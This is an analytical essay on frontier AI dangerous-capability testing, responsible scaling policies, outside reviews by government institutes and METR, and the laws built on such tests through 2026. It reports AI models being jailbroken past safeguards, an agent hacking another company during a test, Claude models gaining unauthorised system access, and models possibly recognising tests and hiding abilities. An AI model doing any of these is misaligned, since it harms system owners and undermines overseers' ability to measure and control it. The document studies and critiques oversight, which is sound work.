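The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers also got past them routinely. This did not count against the release under Anthropic's policy, because the company had concluded that ASL-2 was still appropriate, meaning that the model was not capable enough to need stronger barriers. The case for releasing it therefore depended on its limited abilities, since the safeguards would not have stopped a determined user.

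The institutes refused to certify the model as safe. They called their findings preliminary and wrote that more time or resources could have led to broader findings and different conclusions. They had no power to block the release. Anthropic received their results before the launch and could have acted on them, but neither side had announced in advance what result would cause a delay.

| Release | Main test and access | Main caveat | Could the company undo it? | Role of the test |
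|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC Evals' autonomy test on early versions, without extra training | No reliable judgment possible on the final version | Yes | Confirmed the choice |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Anthropic's own tests, with full access | Possible under-elicitation | Yes | Could have changed it, under a written rule |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own tests, in about a week | Timing "squeezed" | Yes | Apparently confirmed the choice |
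| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta's own uplift studies | None about later improvements by users | No | Probably confirmed the choice |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Two government institutes, before release | Findings preliminary; no verdict on safety | Yes | Informed Anthropic, with no announced rule |

### Did a result ever stop a release?

No dangerous-capability test is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model in 2023 or 2024. The nearest cases are smaller decisions, such as OpenAI's delay of some GPT-4o features. A company may have shelved a model without saying so publicly.

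These releases are limited evidence against the tests, because a good test would have had nothing to stop if none of the models was very dangerous. Most later findings support the view that none was. Even the stronger models of mid-2025 gave novices little clear help in the laboratory, and GPT-4-level agents were poor at long tasks. A test that finds no danger in a safe model may be working properly, but that result alone can't confirm it. Because the companies went ahead after reassuring results, these releases also don't show what they would have done after a worrying one.

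In 2025 Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of an inconclusive result, but still released it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record against Nathan Calvin, a critic of its recent conduct. Amodei attributed Anthropic's very strong biological safeguards partly to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. He also listed the delay of Mythos, one of its most capable models, among safety decisions that had cost the company money.

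Amodei was defending his own company, and he conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision he listed. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. So the results seem to have affected the terms of these releases, and perhaps the timing of one.

An accident had more effect at OpenAI than any published test score. In July 2026 one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which surprised OpenAI's managers. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), which also reported that the company had delayed a release, citing a safety review. Capability tests were supposed to provide this warning earlier, but it came only after an actual intrusion.

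### The argument from limited capabilities in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced pass marks for each release with long risk reports, which argue that the total risk from its models is acceptable. Its pilot report on sabotage, from the summer of 2025, was an early version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for later models within a stated scope.

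The August 2026 report is much more elaborate. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it has 186 pages and covers February to July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern the models' behaviour. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about or from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and it thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. In the next two, it argues that safeguards would probably limit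 the damage. The last two are that the company has examined the threats thoroughly enough and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

In principle these are separate layers of protection. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with enough ability ($C$), a dangerous goal ($M$) and safeguards that fail ($F$). Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(F \mid C, M).$$

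A reviewer who doesn't trust the evidence about goals and safeguards can set the last two terms to 1, the worst case. The risk is then at most $P(C)$. If a model almost certainly lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if it is misaligned and nobody is watching it.

METR's outside review reached a similar conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples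 that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR published the review on 20 October. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their agreement therefore doesn't come from a new series of tests, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after its comments and changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

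The lower the value of $P(C)$ that the capability tests support, the more the conclusion can rest on them alone. Suppose, for illustration, that $P(C)$ is 2%. The risk is then at most 2% even if the other protections are worthless. If a stronger model raises $P(C)$ to 30%, the product of the other two terms has to fall below about 1 in 15 to bring the risk back to 2%. But the reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence was far from good enough to rule out misalignment, and they had doubts about the company's monitoring. The argument could therefore fail quickly as models improve, even if nothing else gets worse.

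The first claim is also uncertain. Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each could make a capability test too reassuring. The third could also weaken the evidence about goals, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Test recognition may therefore make all the terms in the formula look small.

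On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They fall far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to argue that the models could do nothing serious.

METR's reviews of another part of the reports, on AI that automates research and development, show that the evidence can weaken quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

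If METR had relied only on that report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own later capability evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The absence of such reports is more like the accident records other industries use. It becomes informative only after a model has been in use for some time, so it can't support the decision to release the model. METR asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier warning.

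According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

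Outside testers still had little time with each new model. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and used five tasks for its capability tests. It worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Like the government institutes two years earlier, it declined to have its results treated as certification.

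METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought the report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

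## Which laws and safety strategies came to depend on capability testing?

METR reviewed Anthropic's models on terms Anthropic had agreed to. Governments can set their own terms, and from late 2023 several set up testing institutes and began to write tests into law. The resulting American state laws require large developers to publish a testing method and follow it. European law went further and required tests of a certain quality, although nobody had yet agreed on how to run most of them.

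### Two government testers

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the UK's AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and planned to test advanced models before and after release (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The tests would cover chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society, autonomous behaviour such as self-copying, and the strength of safeguards. The institute could not test every model, so it chose which to test partly by the computing power used in training.

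The institute called safety testing "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice", and limited its role accordingly. It would not designate any system as "safe", did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and left release decisions to the companies. It described itself as a "secondary check" and not a regulator.

A secondary check helps most when it fails in different ways from the first. Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and so do the institute's. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both teams use the same weak elicitation, both could miss it close to 20% of the time. The institute had a good reason to keep its methods confidential, which was to stop developers from preparing for its tests, but this also prevented outside researchers from repeating the tests or finding out how much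 they overlapped with the companies' own.

Many policymakers first saw the institute's work in demonstrations at the Bletchley summit. One result was that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. Another, from work with the security firm Trail of Bits, was that models might help novices with a limited number of hacking tasks. That finding came from experts' judgments, with no comparison group of people working without a model. The institute later wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research".

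The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the summit. It placed the institute inside NIST, the standards agency, so the institute was supposed to write guidance on testing as well as run tests. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, which made the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet possible. In June 2025, after President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to arrange voluntary tests with companies, with an emphasis on national security.

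Neither institute could stop a release. Their role was advisory, and advisers can do useful work with imperfect tests as long as nobody treats a test that found no dangerous capability as an approval. Legislators had a harder problem because they had to decide what the law would require companies to do.

### From California to Brussels

Four sets of rules show how differently they answered.

| Rules | Operative words | What they require |
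|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Assess whether a model is "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" | An assessment before release, with a record of any tests; quality judged by reasonableness |
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Publication of the company's own method, and compliance with it |
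| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | As first passed: "describe in detail the testing procedure" | After amendment, much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act (2024), with its Code of Practice (2025) | Evaluate using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | A test of stated quality |

SB 1047 came closest to making a model's release in the United States depend on a test. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure and explain how the procedure dealt with changes people might later make to the model, a problem that Meta's studies of Llama 3.1 left open. The developer would then have had to assess the model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm,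 such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The bill's drafters set no limit on how often a test could be wrong. They required developers to take reasonable care and to consider guidance from the US institute and NIST, which were still developing it. A court would probably have compared a company's tests with its competitors' tests, which were also improvised.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". His reasons had little to do with the quality of tests.

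Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. It applies in full to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has reached them, and they must summarise the results when they release a model. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and a reason within 30 days. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes misleading statements about its risks, but not simply because its tests are poor.

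*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench bad policies, but the public may come to harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose what they do and letting officials check it. On this view, the immaturity of the tests is an argument for the law. But the report also says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and that the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That decision matters a lot because a company can easily comply with a vague framework.

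New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework. Legislators in both California and New York had voted to forbid unreasonably risky releases, but both states ended up with disclosure laws instead. Industry opposition probably explains this better than doubts about the tests, since the companies that disliked the bans were voluntarily promising much the same thing.

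The EU is the only one of these lawmakers to have put the quality of the test into the duty itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised" protocols, which for most dangerous capabilities did not exist when the Act passed in 2024. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, fills in some of what is missing. Companies that sign it promise, among other things:

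- evaluations that are reproducible and whose results hold outside the test environment
- elicitation at least as good as a realistic attacker could manage
- safety margins that allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test
- independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and can't find qualified ones
- no release unless the company judges the remaining risk acceptable

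This list covers most of the weaknesses that researchers had found in earlier tests, and it restores the safety buffer that the Seoul text left out. But "state of the art" is a relative standard. If nobody knows the error rate of the best available test, a company can meet the standard by running it and still not know how likely the test is to have missed a dangerous capability. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator also implies that there may not be enough evaluators, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. Each company also still defines its own levels of acceptable risk.

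These lawmakers all used the amount of computing power spent on training, rather than a capability test, to decide which developers to regulate in the first place. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act start from $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses systemic risk. Biden's officials had adopted a compute threshold as a stopgap in 2023, and it was still the usual method three years later.

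### Who would judge the models?

In 2026 the argument in Washington moved from whether companies should test their models to who should check the results and what officials could do about them. The White House preferred to leave the checking to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

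The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices. In October Politico published a weaker, confidential rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It also required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

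That prediction is plausible because buyers can't easily tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and until something goes wrong, a company benefits from a cheap test that finds nothing. Licensing would help with evaluators' independence and basic competence, but less with the validity of their tests, since a licensing body can't test applicants against an agreed method until one exists.

The draft made it hard for the government to act on a worrying result. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim writes that the court would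 decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm its developer and users.

Anthropic had accepted the burden of proof for itself in 2024, so under its own policy, doubt about Claude Opus 4's biological abilities was enough to require stronger safeguards. Its draft bill would have put that burden on the government, which almost certainly could not have imposed anything based on the same doubt alone.

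One argument for involving the court is that an official who can block a model based on a crude test can also block one for political reasons, and Anthropic had recently been in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company was more worried about rules aimed at itself than about the government failing to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

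Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive made a much tougher proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. Officials could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

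This gives officials the power that the October draft withheld, but they would still have to decide which test results are unacceptable. Some of Amodei's other ideas depend less on that decision. Evaluators who work inside a company with "roughly employee-like access" can notice a neglected safeguard without any benchmark. A waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor is also easy to check, though under the proposal somebody would have to judge whether the model was significantly more capable than the last one. Stanton reports that Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

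The international version was weaker. On 9 November 2026 several governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports President Emmanuel Macron as saying that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models. But the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement. Companies had accepted a similar qualification, "where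 relevant", from the White House in September 2023.

### Tests as the "if"

Many of the people who developed capability tests had a political strategy as well as a scientific one. In 2023 the AI safety community disagreed about what to ask of governments. Some wanted direct limits on AI development as soon as possible, such as a cap on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Others preferred conditional commitments, under which company policies, and later regulation, would require action if evaluations found dangerous capabilities.

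People who expected dangerous AI in three years and people who expected it in 30 could both support the second plan, because it required stopping only if a test showed that a model was dangerous. A company could sign without giving up anything that day. Supporters also hoped that legislators would copy the voluntary policies. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published in October 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described how governments might adopt evaluations as "hard gating" tests. A company whose model might be capable of taking over would have to pass them before scaling up further.

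*RSPs are pauses done right* relied on different tests from the ones companies were running, though. Hubinger had in mind "understanding-based" evaluations, in which developers would show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Nobody could do that in 2023, so even his optimistic scenario assumed that researchers would make a large scientific advance before governments needed to write the rule.

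A cap on computing power doesn't require better capability tests, and a company can't comply with it by testing badly. But it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it has to start before anyone can point to a dangerous model, which makes it much harder to win support for. A pause conditional on test results is easier to agree to, but the test has to detect the danger in time and give a result clear enough to convince people who would lose money by stopping.

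### Did most of the talent go into this plan?

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause reopened the old dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that the choice of conditional commitments had affected where people in AI safety worked more than any other decision. He said money and people went into evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, to develop the tests that would trigger the commitments, and into companies and governments, to write the required responses. He estimated that around 60% of talent and funding had moved into such plans, and thought the effort had largely been wasted.

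Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, objected to the part about her organisation. She wrote that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant replied by naming 14 METR employees who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes then accepted that she had overstated her point, but maintained that most of the 14 had not held full-time technical safety jobs and that METR had taken few experienced researchers away from other work. By comparison, she could name about 30 such people at Anthropic.

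Barnes and Habryka were partly measuring different things. Barnes was counting technical researchers, while Habryka thought the field had a greater shortage of people who could organise, communicate and talk to policymakers. If Habryka is right, METR could have set back the alternative strategy considerably without taking many technical researchers from anyone.

Barnes also described METR's purpose differently, saying it had always aimed to find out how dangerous current AI systems are and to explain this neutrally, so that governments would be better informed if they became willing to act. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with Barnes, explains METR's best-known finding, that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. This fits her description because it is useful to a forecaster or a minister whether or not any company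 has promised to stop when its models reach a particular task length.

Other participants added that interest in evaluations predated the idea of if-then commitments, that many safety researchers worked on neither, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from the plan at least a year earlier.

The 60% figure is the impression of one well-informed person, Habryka, who offered no count of grants or jobs. Any count would depend on how to classify evaluators who cared about measurement and had no strong view on pauses. A researcher could get a better estimate by reviewing the main funders' grants from before and after 2023. Until then, the safest conclusion is that evaluation became one of the most popular careers in AI safety, and that hopes for conditional commitments were one of several reasons.

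Habryka overstated the case when he wrote that no company or country had signed on to if-then commitments, since 16 companies signed one in Seoul. He was closer to the truth about legislation. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to stop when a model reaches a specified score, and the EU's Code comes close to requiring this only through risk levels that each company sets for itself.

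Habryka also thought that governments had shown more appetite for direct regulation, including thresholds for computing power. A defender of the conditional approach replied that he had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, only for using size to decide who has to report. The laws are consistent with the defender's view, since every computing threshold in them determines who is covered and none limits the size of training runs. So the failure of conditional commitments doesn't show that a campaign for immediate limits would have succeeded. Habryka would answer that hardly anyone with money or influence tried such a campaign.

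### A shortage of will or of knowledge?

People who think good tests already exist will see getting companies to adopt them as the remaining problem, and pressure, signed commitments and laws as the remedy. But if the tests don't yet work, researchers also need to learn how to make them work, and a law that requires everyone to run them will mostly produce more inconclusive results.

The Seoul commitments encouraged the first view by listing red-teaming among "current best practices" for companies to implement. Amodei leans the same way in his 2026 essay, arguing that developers and governments largely determine how big the risk is and can make it very small if they choose well. Yet nine months earlier, his company had written that evaluation science was too undeveloped to show whether its models had passed the company's own thresholds. A company that chooses to test carefully may therefore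 still not get a clear answer.

Readers of Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argued about Anthropic's criteria. One complained that the company had acted surprised when models landed in the ambiguous range, after critics had told it the criteria were ambiguous. Another asked for evidence that any critic had suggested better criteria at the time, or had predicted that companies would lose the ability to rule out a danger long before they could confirm it. As far as he knew, good criteria were very hard to write and nobody had managed it. He was largely right about the criteria. The UK government had foreseen part of the problem in October 2023, but it had no better thresholds to offer either.

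Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had come to think binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected, and that policies that look frustratingly vague can still have a large effect. This is a reasonable response to limited knowledge, but it also suits a company that would rather not be bound, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart.

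There is good evidence for a shortage of will too. Another reader of Mowshowitz's essay thought Anthropic could have told governments to intervene now because its models might be dangerous and neither it nor its competitors could tell. Anthropic had said that its uncertainty made a weak case for collective action, but people often act on this kind of uncertainty. An airline grounds a plane when engineers can't explain a warning light, without waiting for proof that the engine is failing. Whether "we can't tell" is a reason to stop depends on who bears the burden of proof, and people would still have to decide that even with better tests.

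The two shortages also make each other worse. Evaluators get ten days with a model, or work unpaid, partly because no law entitles them to more, and that slows the research that would make their results convincing. Unconvincing results make it harder to pass such a law. Mandatory access and embedded evaluators could help with both, which counts in favour of Amodei's outline and the EU's Code even if the tests they rely on are still poor.

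Legislators who doubt that capability tests work have to decide in advance whether a developer may sell a model whose test results are inconclusive. Those who trust the tests can require them, license the testers and expect an answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the decision about inconclusive results to the developer. Anthropic's draft bill would have allowed the sale unless the government could prove an imminent danger in court. The EU's Code requires the developer to judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds, but lets the developer define "acceptable".

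## Was it reasonable to act on immature tests?

Hardly anyone objects to running crude tests, or to adding safeguards when one gives an alarming result. Even *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that companies should probably run evaluations when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. People disagree about what to do when the tests find nothing, especially whether a company may release the model.

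### The case for starting early

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, made an early public case for such policies. METR expected that companies that tied further scaling to test results would halt when dangerous abilities appeared and continue when they hadn't, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" In *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum version of the post under the group's earlier name, METR said it was excited to advance the science of evaluation so that companies could carry out the policies. Companies would commit early, and the tests would improve along the way.

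Some tests did improve with use. The UK institute learned from testing real models how much its token limits had understated their capabilities, and biosecurity researchers went from a trial with a dozen teams to one with 153 people. But people learn from practice only if they find out when they were wrong. Evaluators who clear a model may later see someone else get better performance from it, which helps them improve elicitation, but they will almost never see whether a score predicted an attack. Three years of use have therefore improved evaluators' technique much more than their knowledge of error rates.

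Defenders also expected commitments to create demand for better safety work. Anthropic reports that to meet its ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on that work, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, because the job needed help from many teams with other priorities. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

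Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy, and the company is judging its own work. Its examples mostly show demand for safeguards. There is less evidence that commitments led companies to pay for better tests, though Anthropic did support a long laboratory trial. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold also has a reason not to test too thoroughly for whether it has reached it.

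A third argument is that mistakes could do little harm in 2023 because the models were weak. Karnofsky has said in hindsight that a global pause that year would have sacrificed a lot of useful safety research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. He was less sure in *We're Not Ready*, his essay from the 2023 debate, where he thought it was hard to rule out that a modest scale-up, or better ways of using existing models, would produce catastrophically dangerous ones. He also worried that stolen weights could become more dangerous as techniques improved.

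Mistakes turned out to do little harm, but the tests of 2023 could not have shown this beforehand. Ordinary experience gave people better grounds for confidence, since anyone who gave GPT-4 a long task could see it go off track.

The best argument for early adoption is probably that the alternative was often no testing. No law in 2023 required companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and they were going to release them anyway. Critics such as Oliver Habryka instead compare the policies with a campaign for legal liability or direct limits, but nobody knows whether such a campaign would have succeeded.

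A poor test is better than no test only if people put the right amount of trust in its results. If a company would have been careful without a test but becomes less careful after passing one, the test has made things worse.

### How much should a pass reassure?

Suppose a test catches 60% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the error rates of real dangerous-capability tests. If a share $q$ of all models is dangerous, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

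$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.4q}{0.4q + 0.9(1-q)}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test misses 20 of them and clears 855 of the 950 safe ones, so about 2% of the 875 models that pass are dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the test misses 200 and clears 450 of the 500 safe ones, so about 31% of the 650 models that pass are dangerous.

| Dangerous models among all models | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
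|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 24% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% | 86% |

The test is equally good in every row, and a pass always cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a little more than half. A final figure of 2% is therefore low mostly because few models were dangerous to begin with. As models grow stronger and more of them are dangerous, a pass becomes much less reassuring. If half of all models were dangerous, evaluators would need a test that catches about 98% of the dangerous ones to get back to about 2%.

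The test may also get worse over time, because stronger models are more likely to recognise a test and some might hide their abilities. If the test then catches only 30% of dangerous models, and half of all models are dangerous, a model that passes has a 44% chance of being dangerous.

Alarms, by contrast, become more reliable as dangerous models become more common. About one in four alarms is correct when 5% of models are dangerous, compared with six in seven when half are. People who use such a test in the early years, when few models are dangerous, would therefore find that passes are nearly always right and alarms are usually wrong. By the time they should believe the alarms, they would have spent years explaining them away.

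Given these numbers, releasing a model like GPT-4 after a weak test was fairly reasonable, mainly because releasing it without the test would have been too. A company can't use the same argument for a much stronger model.

Critics object that people treat a clean test result as an assurance of safety, however weak the evidence it provides. Defenders can reply that the better policies never called for this. Anthropic, for example, accepted the burden of proof and added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This reply is good for a company that follows through, but weaker for companies that never accepted that burden and for the public, who mostly heard about testing from announcements such as the White House fact sheets.

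### Pressure to find thresholds uncrossed

The companies that ran the tests also decided what the results meant and bore the consequences of bad ones. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In February 2026, he described how this felt from inside the company.

Under an escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal, a company could in some circumstances keep scaling if rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this plan overestimated how much the world would learn about the risks from capability evaluations, underestimated the range of cases in which a company can neither make a good case that risks are low nor convince others that they are high, or overestimated governments' willingness to act.

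He had imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade others. Instead, Anthropic had been in the grey zone on biological risk for more than nine months.

Karnofsky also described how the old policy's penalties affected the assessments. The next thresholds seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company extreme damage, with little public benefit in his view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

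His admission of pressure is believable because it reflects badly on a system he helped design. His view that nobody gave in to it deserves less weight, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether it has changed their minds, and he was explaining a new policy that removed the penalties.

Critics on LessWrong thought the account conceded what they had said from the start. In a comment on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, Habryka had written that such a plan needed a clear threshold that nobody could game and that would nearly halt AI development. He expected the policies instead to push developers to make AI seem less dangerous until it was too late. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes up a point from another commenter, aysja, that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance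 has failed. He adds that it failed gracefully, because the company noticed.

The critics are right that Karnofsky confirmed a large part of their case. He described a strong incentive to conclude that thresholds had not been crossed, which Williams and Freund also report as one of Anthropic's justifications for the change. But Habryka's early comment was mainly about models that might deceive their developers, and he did not predict the long period in which companies could show neither safety nor danger. One reader of Mowshowitz's other essay on the policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, looked for written predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, that Anthropic's policy would prove empty. The reader found none, though Habryka recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions in 2024 in front of some 30 people. The reader did find Barnett and Thiergart's two papers, which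 argued only that evaluations can't prove a model safe.

Karnofsky's answer to the incentive problem is to separate measurement from punishment. Anthropic's new risk reports describe the danger but don't by themselves stop a release, so their writers have less to lose by being frank. Mowshowitz agrees that this should make the reports more honest and complete. But a frank report may then change nothing, because a bad result has weaker consequences under the new policy. The stronger consequences under the old policy were a reason to avoid finding a bad result.

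It has probably not removed the temptation entirely. METR later found that Anthropic's August 2026 report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although people can misjudge a trend without any pressure. Customers, investors and the prospect of regulation give companies other reasons to prefer a reassuring report.

### Can a weak standard harden into law?

Opponents of early adoption also feared that governments would copy the companies' policies and then consider the problem solved. Hubinger replied that passing such policies into law would make it "easier not harder" to get better rules later. He thought his critics disagreed mainly because they expected AI to advance too quickly for anyone to revise the first law. His own plan, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, depended on revision because it needed tests of models' inner workings that nobody could yet run.

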